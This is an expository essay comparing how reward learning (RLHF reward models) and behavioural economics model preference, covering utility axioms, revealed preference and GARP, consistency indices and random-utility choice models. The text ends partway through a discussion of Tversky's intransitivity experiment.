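# How preference is modelled in reward learning and behavioural economics, and where the models conflict

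## Preference, utility and reward: the basic notions

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do, choose or say. It uses evidence such as demonstrations, ratings or comparisons between two answers to fit a reward function, which is a rule that gives each situation or response a number. Developers then train a machine to score highly on that function. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use on chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In RLHF, developers first train a reward model to score text, using pairwise judgements from many crowdworkers, and then train a language model to produce text that scores well (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, 2023). Behavioural economics also studies people's choices, with methods that come largely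 from psychology. Both fields need a model of preference, but their usual models differ on the basic question of whether a person's preferences exist before anyone asks about them.

A person's choices and stated prices can imply opposite preferences. Suppose bet A offers a good chance of a small prize, and bet B a poor chance of a large one. A woman is offered a choice between them and takes A. When later asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, she says $4 for A and $5 for B. A system that learns her preferences so it can pick bets for her will pick A if it learns only from choices, and B if it learns only from prices. If it learns from both, it has to treat at least one of her answers as a mistake, and it can't tell from the data which one. The prices here are illustrative, but the pattern is a robust experimental finding.

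### Rankings and utility functions

A preference relation is a ranking of options. Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B" in the person's eyes. She strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent, written A ∼ B, when both hold. Theorists usually ask two things of such a ranking:

- Completeness: for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

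Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks. A person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). The same encyclopedia's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of gap. Reflection could fill the first in only one way, so a full ranking existed all along. It could fill the second in several ways, with nothing settling beforehand which. In the third, the person cannot compare the two options at all. In all three cases she will still give an answer if pressed, and that answer will look like any other in a dataset.

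The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. A collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A, pays to get C, pays to get B, and pays to get A again, so she ends with the same stamp and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that she will pay for every swap whatever has happened before, but a collector who foresees the loss can refuse. A cycle can also seem reasonable. Someone choosing among three cars might compare one pair on speed, another on safety, and the third on looks, because those are the features that stand out in each pair. The philosopher John Broome replies that if the comparison changes what the car is to the buyer, a full description of the option should include that change, and if it doesn't, her ranking should stay the same. This reply can make almost any evidence consistent with transitivity.

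A utility function u gives each option a number so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A is at least as preferred as B (A ≽ B). With finitely many options, such a function exists if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. If the choice and the prices of the woman with the bets both reflect her ranking, no utility function fits them both.

With infinitely many options, completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee that a utility function exists. Take bundles of two goods and a person who always wants more of good 1, and looks at good 2 only to break ties. Her ranking is called "lexicographic" because it works like the order of words in a dictionary. The economist Gérard Debreu showed that no utility function represents this ranking, although it is complete and transitive, a result that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*. For every quantity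 x of good 1, a utility function would have to give the bundle (x, 1) a higher number than (x, 0), so each x would take up its own interval on the number line, and no two of these intervals could overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are only countably many fractions and uncountably many quantities x. Debreu's theorem of 1954 adds the condition of continuity, which rules out sudden jumps: if each bundle in one sequence is at least as good as its partner in another, the same holds for the bundles that the two sequences approach. Over ordinary spaces of goods, a complete, transitive and continuous ranking always has a utility function. Real datasets are finite, so in practice completeness and transitivity are usually enough.

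The modern theory starts with a person's ranking of options and uses utility numbers only to represent that ranking, not to measure pleasure. Many nineteenth-century economists did think of utility as an amount of pleasure, until Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure pleasure accurately enough and that economics should make do with rankings.

### Why a ranking is not enough under risk

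A utility function is ordinal if its numbers represent only the order of the options. Any other numbers in the same order would represent that order equally well, so averages of them are meaningless. Suppose one coin toss yields outcomes with utilities 2 or 4, and another yields outcomes with utilities 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which makes the second toss look better.

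A cardinal utility function also represents the relative sizes of the gaps between options. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, following an idea of Frank Ramsey's, derived these from lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We adjust the odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If she is indifferent at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale. Its utility is then 3/4 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if we set them at 1 and 5.

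This procedure takes for granted that she values a lottery at its expected utility, the sum of the prizes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences justify that. To completeness and transitivity they added two axioms:

- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance p of B and otherwise C is at least as good as the same chance p of A and otherwise C.

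A person's ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if it orders them by the expected value of some utility function u. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, so any other utility function that represents the ranking in this way has the form a·u + b, with a > 0.

People object to both of the added axioms, continuity and independence. Many say that no chance of winning $10 could make up for any risk of death, which contradicts continuity, but the same people would accept the small risk of crossing a road to pick up a $10 note. Independence requires a person comparing two lotteries to ignore whatever they have in common. Critics object that the value of an outcome can depend on what else was possible, since ending up with nothing may be worse when a sure prize was on offer.

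The theorem also doesn't make one person's utilities comparable with another's, which matters for RLHF. Two people can rank every lottery the same way even if one loves Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. A reward model trained on the preferences of many crowdworkers nevertheless puts them all on one scale.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning describes a system that acts in steps. The state is the situation at a given step, the action is what the system does there, and the reward function gives a number for the state, the action or the result. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return adds up the rewards over time, usually with less weight on later ones:

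G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Training looks for a policy whose expected return is high.

A delivery robot can take one of two paths. The short path takes one step and reaches the customer with probability 0.9, but otherwise ends in a ditch. The long path takes two steps and always reaches the customer. The reward is 10 for a delivery, −20 for the ditch and 0 for anything else, and the discount factor γ is 0.8. The short path has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and the long path has 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the best policy takes the long path. If the reward for the ditch is −5 instead, the short path has an expected return of 8.5 and becomes the better choice. In both versions, a prompt delivery is better than a late one, and a late one is better than the ditch. A learner that recovered only the person's ranking of these outcomes, even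 perfectly, therefore could not determine which path the robot should take, because the choice also depends on how far apart the rewards are.

For a chatbot, the state is the text so far and the basic action is the next word or fragment of a word. RLHF, as Lambert and colleagues describe it, simplifies this by having the reward model score the response only when it is complete and setting γ to 1, so the whole response counts as a single action.

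The closest thing to the utility of an outcome is the return of a whole course of events, of which the reward at one step is only a part. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms justify a utility function over whole courses of events, but treating this utility as a discounted sum of separate rewards requires a further assumption. Lambert and colleagues treat the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as the theoretical justification for reward models. They also note that reinforcement learning assumes the same state and action always yield the same reward, whereas people's preferences change with experience.

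### Three uses of the word "preference"

Economists, philosophers and engineers use "preference" to mean at least three different things, and much of the disagreement between reward learning and behavioural economics comes from switching between these meanings.

Preference can mean a pattern in choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice and dropping psychology altogether. Preferences in this sense are almost automatically complete, since a person who must choose always chooses something. The woman with the bets simply has one pattern in her choices and another in her prices.

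Preference can also mean a mental state that causes choices. Most philosophers take this view, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two of their reasons. First, a student's choice of course depends on where she believes each course will lead as well as on what she wants, so the same choice can come from quite different preferences. Second, people have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which ticket wins a lottery. Some recent defenders of the choice-based meaning answer that, for the purposes of economics, there are good reasons to leave the causes of choice unexamined.

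Finally, a preference can be a standard of what is good for the person. But people want things out of ignorance, or want things that defeat their own aims. Philosophers therefore often appeal to the preferences a person would have if she were calm, fully informed and free of reasoning errors, though those preferences are hard to discover. People also choose out of concern for others, or from a sense of duty, in ways that leave them worse off. This makes it hard to tie preference closely to both choice and welfare.

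In reward learning, engineers typically record choices, fit a function meant to explain them, and then train a system as if a high score were good for the user. Each step needs its own justification.

### Two accounts and five predictions

The fields disagree mostly about the mental state. On the latent utility account, a person has a utility function before any question comes up, and her answers come from it, perhaps with some error. On the constructed preference account, she forms the preference while answering, from whatever the question and the setting make salient. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic quotes Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler's comparison to three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Only the third represents constructed preference, since the other two assume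 there is already a value to report, with or without bias. Slovic holds that the evidence favours the third umpire's view.

The latent utility and constructed preference accounts differ over whether a person's utility function can depend on the occasion. Let c stand for everything about the occasion apart from the options being compared, including the wording, the method of asking, the rest of the menu and the date. Latent utility in its simple form uses one function u(A) for every c. The person may make errors, as in the Bradley–Terry model that most RLHF uses, but changes in c do not systematically reverse her ranking. Constructed preference uses a function u(A, c), so a change in c can reverse the order of A and B.

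Latent utility in its simple form makes five predictions, and they organise the evidence on both sides.

| Prediction | What changes | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency across budgets | Prices and income | If she buys X when she could afford Y, she does not buy Y elsewhere when she could afford X, unless she is indifferent |
| Menu independence | A third option joins the menu | Her ranking of the first two |
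| Procedure invariance | She chooses, rates or prices the options | Her ranking |
| Description invariance | One wording replaces an equivalent one | Her ranking |
| Stability over time | The date of the question | Her ranking, if nothing relevant has happened in between |

The bets put procedure invariance in doubt. Suppose she is indifferent between each bet and the price she set on it, which was $4 for A and $5 for B. She chose A over B, so $4 ∼ A ≻ B ∼ $5, and by transitivity she prefers $4 to $5, which she surely does not. So either her ranking is not transitive, or choosing and pricing do not reveal the same ranking. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The Causes of Preference Reversal*, attribute the reversal mainly to the second failure, and especially to the high prices people set on bets like B.

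All five predictions hold only if the options and the information are the same. A polite guest may refuse the last apple in a bowl but take an apple when there is also an orange. This formally violates menu independence, but taking the last piece of fruit is arguably a different option from taking an apple and leaving an orange. Information can differ too. A shopper in an unfamiliar market can learn from the menu what is normal there, and a patient can pick up hints of a doctor's opinion from the doctor's choice of words. Broome's method of redescribing options handles such cases well. Without limits on redescription, however, any result that contradicts a prediction can be explained as a choice between new options, and latent utility no longer predicts anything. Experimenters therefore have to decide before the test which differences count.

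The idea that people construct their preferences runs a similar risk, because "it depends on the context" rules out very little. It becomes testable when someone predicts which feature of the context will change the answer, and in which direction. For example, one could predict that asking for a price in dollars will draw attention to the dollar prizes and so favour bet B. Consistent answers do not refute the idea, because people may construct the same preference in the same way each time.

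Defenders of latent utility can also give up the simple form of their view. The economist Charles Plott argued that people have stable preferences but have to discover them through practice, so their early answers are poor evidence. Daniel Kahneman rejected this "discovered preference" hypothesis, as Sugden recounts in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024). The hypothesis does make its own prediction, that inconsistency should shrink with experience. It also implies that a reward learner should let the woman play the bets for a while and then ask her again.

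## Revealed preference: utility as consistency between choices

Consistency across budgets, the first of the five predictions, has the oldest formal test, which came from Samuelson's attempt to do without utility. His 1938 theory used only prices and purchases. If a shopper buys bundle X when she could have afforded bundle Y, she reveals a preference for X over Y. His one requirement, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), is that she never also reveals a preference for Y over X. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that satisfying a stronger version of the axiom is equivalent to maximising a utility function. Samuelson took this as a vindication, although it brought utility back into the theory.

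### Two purchases that contradict each other

A shopper buys rice and beans. On Monday rice costs 1 a kilo and beans cost 2, and she buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans, or (2, 4). On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys (4, 2). She spends 10 each day, and each day the other bundle would have cost only 8.

On Monday she could therefore have had (4, 2) and a little more of both goods. She took (2, 4), so she ranks (2, 4) at least as high as that larger bundle. If she prefers more to less, she ranks the larger bundle above (4, 2), so (2, 4) ≻ (4, 2). The same reasoning on Tuesday gives (4, 2) ≻ (2, 4). No utility function that rises with the amount of food fits her choices on both days.

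The test needs the condition that the shopper prefers more to less. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant utility function fits any purchases, because someone who is indifferent between all bundles might buy any of them. The test therefore always checks utility maximisation together with an assumption about what the shopper wants.

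A contradiction can also involve three or more purchases. In the next example, the shopper buys rice, beans and oil, and the table shows the cost of three bundles at three sets of prices.

| Prices | Cost of A = (1, 2, 0) | Cost of B = (0, 1, 2) | Cost of C = (2, 0, 1) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 2) | 7 | 6 | 8 | A |
| (2, 3, 2) | 8 | 7 | 6 | B |
| (2, 2, 3) | 6 | 8 | 7 | C |

No two of these purchases contradict each other, so they satisfy WARP. But she reveals a preference for A over B, for B over C, and for C over A.

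The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles of any length that contain a strict preference. Write pᵗ·xˢ for the cost of bundle xˢ at the prices of purchase t. Purchase t reveals that xᵗ is at least as good as xˢ, written xᵗ R xˢ, if pᵗ·xˢ ≤ pᵗ·xᵗ. It reveals a strict preference, written xᵗ P xˢ, if pᵗ·xˢ < pᵗ·xᵗ. GARP forbids any chain x¹ R x² R … R xᴷ that closes with xᴷ P x¹. One link has to be strict because a cycle without a strict link could mean that the consumer is indifferent between the bundles.

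### What Afriat's theorem proves

Anyone who maximises a strictly increasing utility function obeys GARP, since a cycle would require the first bundle to have more utility than itself. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse. If a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous, strictly increasing utility function gives every chosen bundle at least as much utility as anything else the shopper could have afforded.

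The proof shows how to build the function. For each purchase t, we look for a utility level uᵗ and a positive number λᵗ, which acts as the value of an extra unit of money, such that for every pair of purchases

uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ).

Such numbers exist exactly when GARP holds, and a computer can find them by linear programming. The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest value of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ) over all purchases t. The inequalities ensure that each chosen bundle xᵗ gets utility uᵗ. Any other bundle she could have afforded when she chose xᵗ costs no more than xᵗ at prices pᵗ, so its utility is at most uᵗ.

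Suppose the shopper had bought her two bundles the other way round, (4, 2) on Monday and (2, 4) on Tuesday, spending 8 each day. The other bundle would have cost 10 each time, so GARP holds. If we set both utility levels to 0 and both values of λ to 1, the utility of r kilos of rice and b kilos of beans is

U(r, b) = the smaller of r + 2b − 8 and 2r + b − 8.

This function makes her indifferent between the two bundles. So does the product r × b, which also fits her purchases but ranks many other bundles differently. If we raise Tuesday's utility level in the first function from 0 to 1, the new function still fits and ranks (2, 4) above (4, 2). Raising Monday's level instead gives the opposite ranking. Her purchases are consistent, but they don't settle which of the two bundles she would take if she could have either. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) makes the general point that many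 utility functions can fit the same finite dataset.

Afriat's function is also concave, which means that a mixture of two bundles has at least the average of their utilities. The construction guarantees this, so it is not a finding about the shopper. If her purchases fit any ranking in which, for every bundle, she would prefer some slightly different one, they also fit a concave utility function, so a finite record of purchases at fixed prices can never refute concavity.

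The theorem also does not show that she consults a utility function. A shopper who always spends half her money on rice and half on beans behaves exactly as if she maximised r × b, the quantity of rice times the quantity of beans. She will never violate GARP, even if she follows the rule out of habit. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant in an investment experiment who spent about the same amount on each of three assets in round after round. Her choices fit a utility function perfectly, but they would look the same whether she was weighing risks or just dividing her money by three.

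### How large is a contradiction?

A set of choices either satisfies GARP or violates it, so economists also measure how severe a violation is. The most common measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). We multiply every budget by a fraction e before checking what the shopper could afford, and the index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the first example, e = 0.9 leaves her 9 each day, which is still more than the 8 that the rejected bundle costs, so the contradiction remains. At e = 0.8 the rejected bundle costs exactly what she has, so she could be indifferent between the two bundles, and her CCEI is 0.8.

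Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the shortfall as wasted money. If her score is 0.8, then under every well-behaved utility function she could have reached the same utility for about 20% less on at least one day. Under some such function, she never wasted materially more than 20% on any day.

A consumer can miss a saving without being wasteful. In Polisson and Quah's example, someone buys one unit of each of two goods when both cost 1, and two units of each when both cost 2. She spends 10 in all, but could have bought the same two bundles for 8 by buying the larger one when prices were lower. She may have had a reason to buy more the second time, such as a festival. Her choices do not conflict, because she could not have afforded the larger bundle with the smaller budget she spent the first time.

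The money pump index measures what a trader could gain from her, as a share of what she spends. He could buy (4, 2) for 8 at Monday's prices and sell it to her for 10 at Tuesday's, then buy (2, 4) for 8 at Tuesday's prices and sell it to her for 10 at Monday's. He makes 4 out of the 20 she spends, so the index is 0.2. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of her choices that are consistent with each other, here one half. The minimum cost index is the lowest cost of removing enough revealed preferences to break every cycle, also as a share of her spending, here 2 out of 20, or 0.1.

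These measures differ more in what they mean than in how they rank people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, calculated all four for the same people and found an average correlation of 0.809 between them. Andrews notes that the CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails, because the slightest cut in the budgets can break a cycle that depends on an exact tie. The money pump index detects such cases, but it can jump when a choice changes only slightly.

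### What people do when they face many budgets

A good consistency score means little if random choices would usually earn one too. Suppose someone spends 10 at Monday's prices and 10 at Tuesday's, and picks the share for rice at random each day. She contradicts herself only if she buys less than 3⅓ kilos of rice on Monday and less than 3⅓ kilos of beans on Tuesday. Each happens with probability one third, so she passes the test eight times out of nine. If one budget allows everything the other does and more, she cannot fail. Experimenters therefore use many budgets that cross each other and compare people's scores with those of simulated random choosers.

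Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran a large experiment of this kind with a representative sample of Dutch people. Participants made 25 decisions, dividing tokens between two accounts whose exchange rates changed at random between rounds. The average score was 0.881. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, and this link remained after the researchers controlled for correlates of unobserved constraints, preferences and beliefs. Choi and colleagues concluded that the test captures a decision-making ability that "applies across domains".

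Dembo and colleagues analysed a harder test, using data that Ahn, Choi, Gale and Kariv had published in 2014. In that experiment, 154 people each divided money between three assets 50 times. Each asset paid out in one of three possible outcomes, and participants knew the probability of only one outcome. Only 20 participants (13%) were perfectly consistent. Dembo and colleagues compared the whole group with 168 people who faced the same task but knew all the probabilities.

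| Share of participants with at least this score | CCEI, some probabilities unknown | CCEI, all probabilities known |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.991 | 0.996 |
| 50% | 0.964 | 0.968 |
| 75% | 0.924 | 0.913 |
| 90% | 0.864 | 0.828 |
| 99% | 0.762 | 0.668 |

Most people made choices that contradicted each other, but the inconsistencies were usually small. The median participant in either group wasted less than 4% of the budget. This supports latent utility as an approximation, provided that the model also accounts for error, since the same person may choose differently when offered the same choice again. Expected utility has less support. None of the 154 participants fit it perfectly, and only 28.6% scored above 0.9 when Dembo and colleagues required choices to be consistent with it.

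Using three assets also made it possible to separate GARP violations from WARP violations. With two goods, any data that violate GARP also violate WARP, but with three, data can violate GARP alone, as the choices of rice, beans and oil did. Everyone in the 154 who violated GARP had at least one pair of directly contradictory choices, and only 25 people had any longer cycle without such a pair inside it. Dembo and colleagues interpret a contradictory pair as a failure of completeness, meaning that the person had no full ranking to apply. We would expect such gaps if preferences are constructed, but a careless click would produce the same pair.

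### Consistency in the supermarket

If consistency is a general ability, people who show it in an experiment should show it elsewhere. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,055 frequent customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They calculated one consistency score from 24 months of meat and vegetable purchases and another from an experiment with 22 investment decisions. The average scores were almost the same, 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment. But customers' scores in one setting had no detectable relation to their scores in the other, on any of the four indices used.

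Part of the explanation may be that the supermarket scores are very noisy. Both sets of scores easily beat those of simulated people who chose uniformly at random, of whom only 6.2% scored above 0.9 in the supermarket and 1.5% in the experiment. For a more realistic comparison, Chen and colleagues kept each customer's budgets but shuffled her spending shares between them, which preserved her habits but broke their link to prices. At the 5% level, this test distinguished 77.06% of customers from random choosers in the experiment, but only 22.65% in the supermarket. Scores that mostly reflect chance cannot correlate strongly with anything. The supermarket scores did not reflect chance alone, though, because people who shopped more often scored higher.

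Some apparent contradictions in supermarket purchases may also be changes in taste. What customers buy in spring fits different preferences from what they buy in autumn and winter, perhaps because vegetables are fresher in spring. Analysing the seasons together makes this reasonable change look like an inconsistency.

In a second experiment with 302 other customers, scores did correlate between tasks, at 0.412 for investing and sharing money with a stranger, 0.305 for investing and buying food, and 0.254 for sharing and buying food. Some of this may be because people used the same rules of thumb in different tasks. People who picked options near the middle of the screen in the investment task were more than twice as likely as others to do so in the sharing task. The results therefore count against a single, general ability to follow one's preferences, and the link with wealth that Choi and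 colleagues found needs another explanation.

In the first experiment, the average score also rose with practice, from 0.967 in the first half of the decisions to 0.981 in the second, as Plott's discovered preference hypothesis predicts. But the choices in the two halves fit different preferences, so practice may have changed what people wanted as well as how accurately they chose it.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applied the same tests to the language model GPT-3.5, which made 25 decisions in each of four domains and, according to Andrews, averaged above 0.997 in every one. Andrews cautions that these tests used only two goods and few budgets, and that a model can be perfectly consistent while pursuing bad aims.

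### Sen's objection

All these tests assume that certain patterns of choice are inconsistent in themselves. The economist Amartya Sen denied this in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). He argued that choices are acts and, unlike statements, conflict only in light of what the person is trying to do.

Sen's best-known example is the polite guest who refuses the last apple in the bowl but takes one when there are two. This guest violates menu independence, while a second guest who takes an apple in both cases satisfies it. But if the second guest was trying to be polite, he is the one who failed. An observer who knows only what the two guests took can't tell which of them acted against their own aims.

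In another of Sen's examples, you would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but you go home if he offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because you learn something about him from the longer menu. Budgets can carry information too. The shopper with the rice and beans bought more of whichever good was more expensive. If she takes a high price as a sign of quality, she has not contradicted herself, because she thought Monday's beans were better than Tuesday's.

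Broome's method of redescribing the options can remove the conflict, but to choose the right description we have to know that the guest cares about manners, and Samuelson wanted to leave such motives out. The same formal pattern appears in decoy effects, where an unattractive third option changes people's choices between the other two for no such obvious motive. We can't tell from the pattern alone whether someone is being polite or has been swayed by a decoy.

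### Behaviourism and mentalism

Behaviourists about preference hold that a utility function is only a compact description of choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). On their account, saying that a person maximises utility just means that her choices are consistent. Brain scans and reports of feelings cannot refute such a model, because it describes only choices. When menus themselves matter to people, behaviourists can also study choices between menus. Gul and Pesendorfer had done this in earlier work on temptation, where a person who picks a restaurant that serves no dessert reveals that she prefers the shorter menu. This lets economists study self-control through choices alone, but a motive such as a guest's politeness will show up only if someone also observes her choosing between menus.

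Mentalists hold that preferences are mental causes of choices. One objection to defining preference by choice is that choice also depends on belief. The philosopher Daniel Hausman illustrates this in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) with Romeo, who would rather live with Juliet than die but takes poison because he wrongly believes she is dead. Game theory also poses a difficulty because it needs players' preferences even over outcomes that their opponents' moves will prevent.

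Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), argue from scientific practice. Physicists accept that electrons are real because their best theories include them, even though nobody observes them directly. If the best explanations of choice refer to preferences and beliefs, economists have the same kind of reason to accept those as real. Choices would then be one source of evidence about preferences, along with others, such as what people say. This argument depends on whether theories that posit such mental states explain choices better than theories that don't. It also doesn't support latent utility in particular, because a preference that someone forms while answering is a mental state too.

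Johanna Thoma defends revealed preference against criticism like Hausman's in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021). She grants that economists need some facts about the mind, including beliefs, to describe the options a person faces. Romeo, for example, believes he is choosing between dying and living without Juliet. But once economists have described the options, they can still treat preference as a pattern in choices, without a theory of what produces the pattern. This is useful when many psychological processes could lead to the same behaviour, as with the investor who divides her money by three.

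Thoma's position may be enough for an economist who wants to predict demand under familiar conditions. A reward learner has a harder task because it must act for people in new situations, sometimes with better information than they had. A system that learned only from Romeo's choice would infer that he wanted to die, and would still act on that after Juliet woke. Avoiding this mistake would require information about what Romeo believed, which his choice of the poison does not reveal.

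## Utility with random error: the model both fields share

Tests such as GARP treat every choice as a true expression of preference, but people often choose differently when the same two options come up again. Many researchers have found this with gambles, including John Hey and Chris Orme in 1994. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (2025), Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues offered 103 students in Zurich the same 37 pairs of lotteries four times each, in random order. All but three changed their answer to at least one pair.

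Economics and reward learning usually model inconsistent choices in the same way. Both assume that a person has a fixed, unobserved utility function, but that a random error enters each time she compares options, so she sometimes picks a worse one. This assumption is called random utility.

### Where the formula comes from

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the first version in 1927. At the moment of choice, a person values option A at u(A) + ε_A and option B at u(B) + ε_B, where u is her fixed utility and each ε is a random error. She picks A if the first sum is larger, so

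P(A over B) = P(ε_B − ε_A < u(A) − u(B)) = F(u(A) − u(B)).

Here F(d) is the probability that the difference between the two errors is less than d. Thurstone assumed normally distributed errors, which makes F the cumulative normal curve.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry started from a different idea. They gave each option a positive strength v and set the probability of choosing A over B at v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)), so an option three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce extended the rule to longer menus, where each option's probability is its share of the total strength. If we define utility as the logarithm of strength and write d for u(A) − u(B), the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

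P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

This is the logistic function of the difference in utility, and economists call the model the logit.

The economist Daniel McFadden derived the logit from utility plus an error in 1974. He assumed that the errors are independent and follow an extreme-value distribution, P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)), which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Suppose the error on A is x. The person picks A if the error on B is less than x + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−x − d)). We multiply this by the density of x, which is exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)), and integrate over all values of x:

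P(A over B) = ∫ exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x) · (1 + exp(−d))) dx.

Substituting t = exp(−x) turns this into the integral of exp(−t · (1 + exp(−d))) from 0 to infinity, which is 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Each additional option adds an exponential term inside the bracket, and the result is Luce's rule.

McFadden used people's existing travel choices to predict demand for the San Francisco area's BART railway before it opened. In work like this, the error covers everything about the traveller and the trip that the economist can't observe. Developers use the same formula to train reward models on human comparisons, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes.

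### How errors measure utility

The probability depends only on the difference d, so adding 100 to every utility doesn't change it. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons can therefore identify only differences in reward. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every utility and every error doesn't change any choice. The logit sets the unit by fixing the spread of the errors. Suppose two people both value tea 1 unit more than coffee, but the second person's errors are half as large. The first picks tea 73% of the time and the second 88%. A logit fitted to each person separately would estimate the differences as 1 and 2, although the true difference is 1 for both.

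Within one person's choices, though, error rates show the relative sizes of utility differences, which a purely ordinal theory rules out. If she picks A over B 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and the logit gives a utility difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. If she picks B over C 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and the difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. So the gap between B and C is exactly twice the gap between A and B. This measurement depends on her errors, because someone who always picked A over B and B over C would reveal only a ranking.

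The price is that the answer depends on the error we assume. The table applies three assumptions to the same two percentages.

| Assumed distribution of the difference between the errors | Gap between B and C, as a multiple of the gap between A and B | Predicted chance of A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.0 | 96.4% |
| Normal | 1.9 | 97.5% |
| Uniform | 1.6 | 100% |

Offering her A and C many times could rule out the uniform error, but telling the logistic from the normal would take a very large number of choices. All three rows also assume that errors are equally large for every pair. If A and B are unusually hard to compare, a large gap in utility could still produce only 75%. The scale inferred from errors also need not match the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, which comes from choices between lotteries.

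### The red bus and the blue bus

A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds an otherwise identical blue bus. We would expect her to keep driving half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time, but the logit predicts she will drive only a third of the time.

The prediction follows from the axiom behind Luce's rule, the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on what else is on the menu. The ratio for the car and the red bus started at 1 to 1, so it must stay 1 to 1. She doesn't care about the colour of a bus, so the ratio for the two buses is also 1 to 1, and each of the three options has a probability of one third. IIA is stronger than menu independence, which requires only that the ranking stays the same.

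This goes wrong because McFadden's derivation gives the two buses independent errors, but whatever puts her off the red bus on a rainy morning puts her off the blue one too. If both buses share the same error, random utility gives the expected answer, so IIA is a property of the logit, not of random utility in general. Random utility does imply the weaker property that adding an option can never make an old option more likely to be chosen, as long as the menu doesn't affect the utilities or the errors. This holds because anyone who would pick the old option from the longer menu would also pick it from the shorter one.

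### Choices that go round in a circle

When choices vary, transitivity needs a definition in terms of probabilities. Suppose a person picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time.

- Weak stochastic transitivity: she picks A over C at least half the time.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: she picks A over C at least as often as the higher of the other two probabilities.

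Both hold whenever the choice probability is a fixed, increasing function of the difference in utility, as in Thurstone's model and the logit. This is because the difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C.

Strong stochastic transitivity is doubtful when some pairs of options are easier to compare than others. A traveller who can't decide between Paris and Rome might choose each half the time, but always choose a trip to Paris with a free dollar over the same trip without one. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires her to choose Paris and the dollar over Rome every time, but a dollar is unlikely to end her indecision. The two Paris trips are easier to compare than the two cities, and a single fixed error can't represent that difference.

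In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce violations of the weak condition using five gambles, a to e. From a to e, the chance of winning rose in equal steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances only as the shaded part of a disc. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when comparing a with e.

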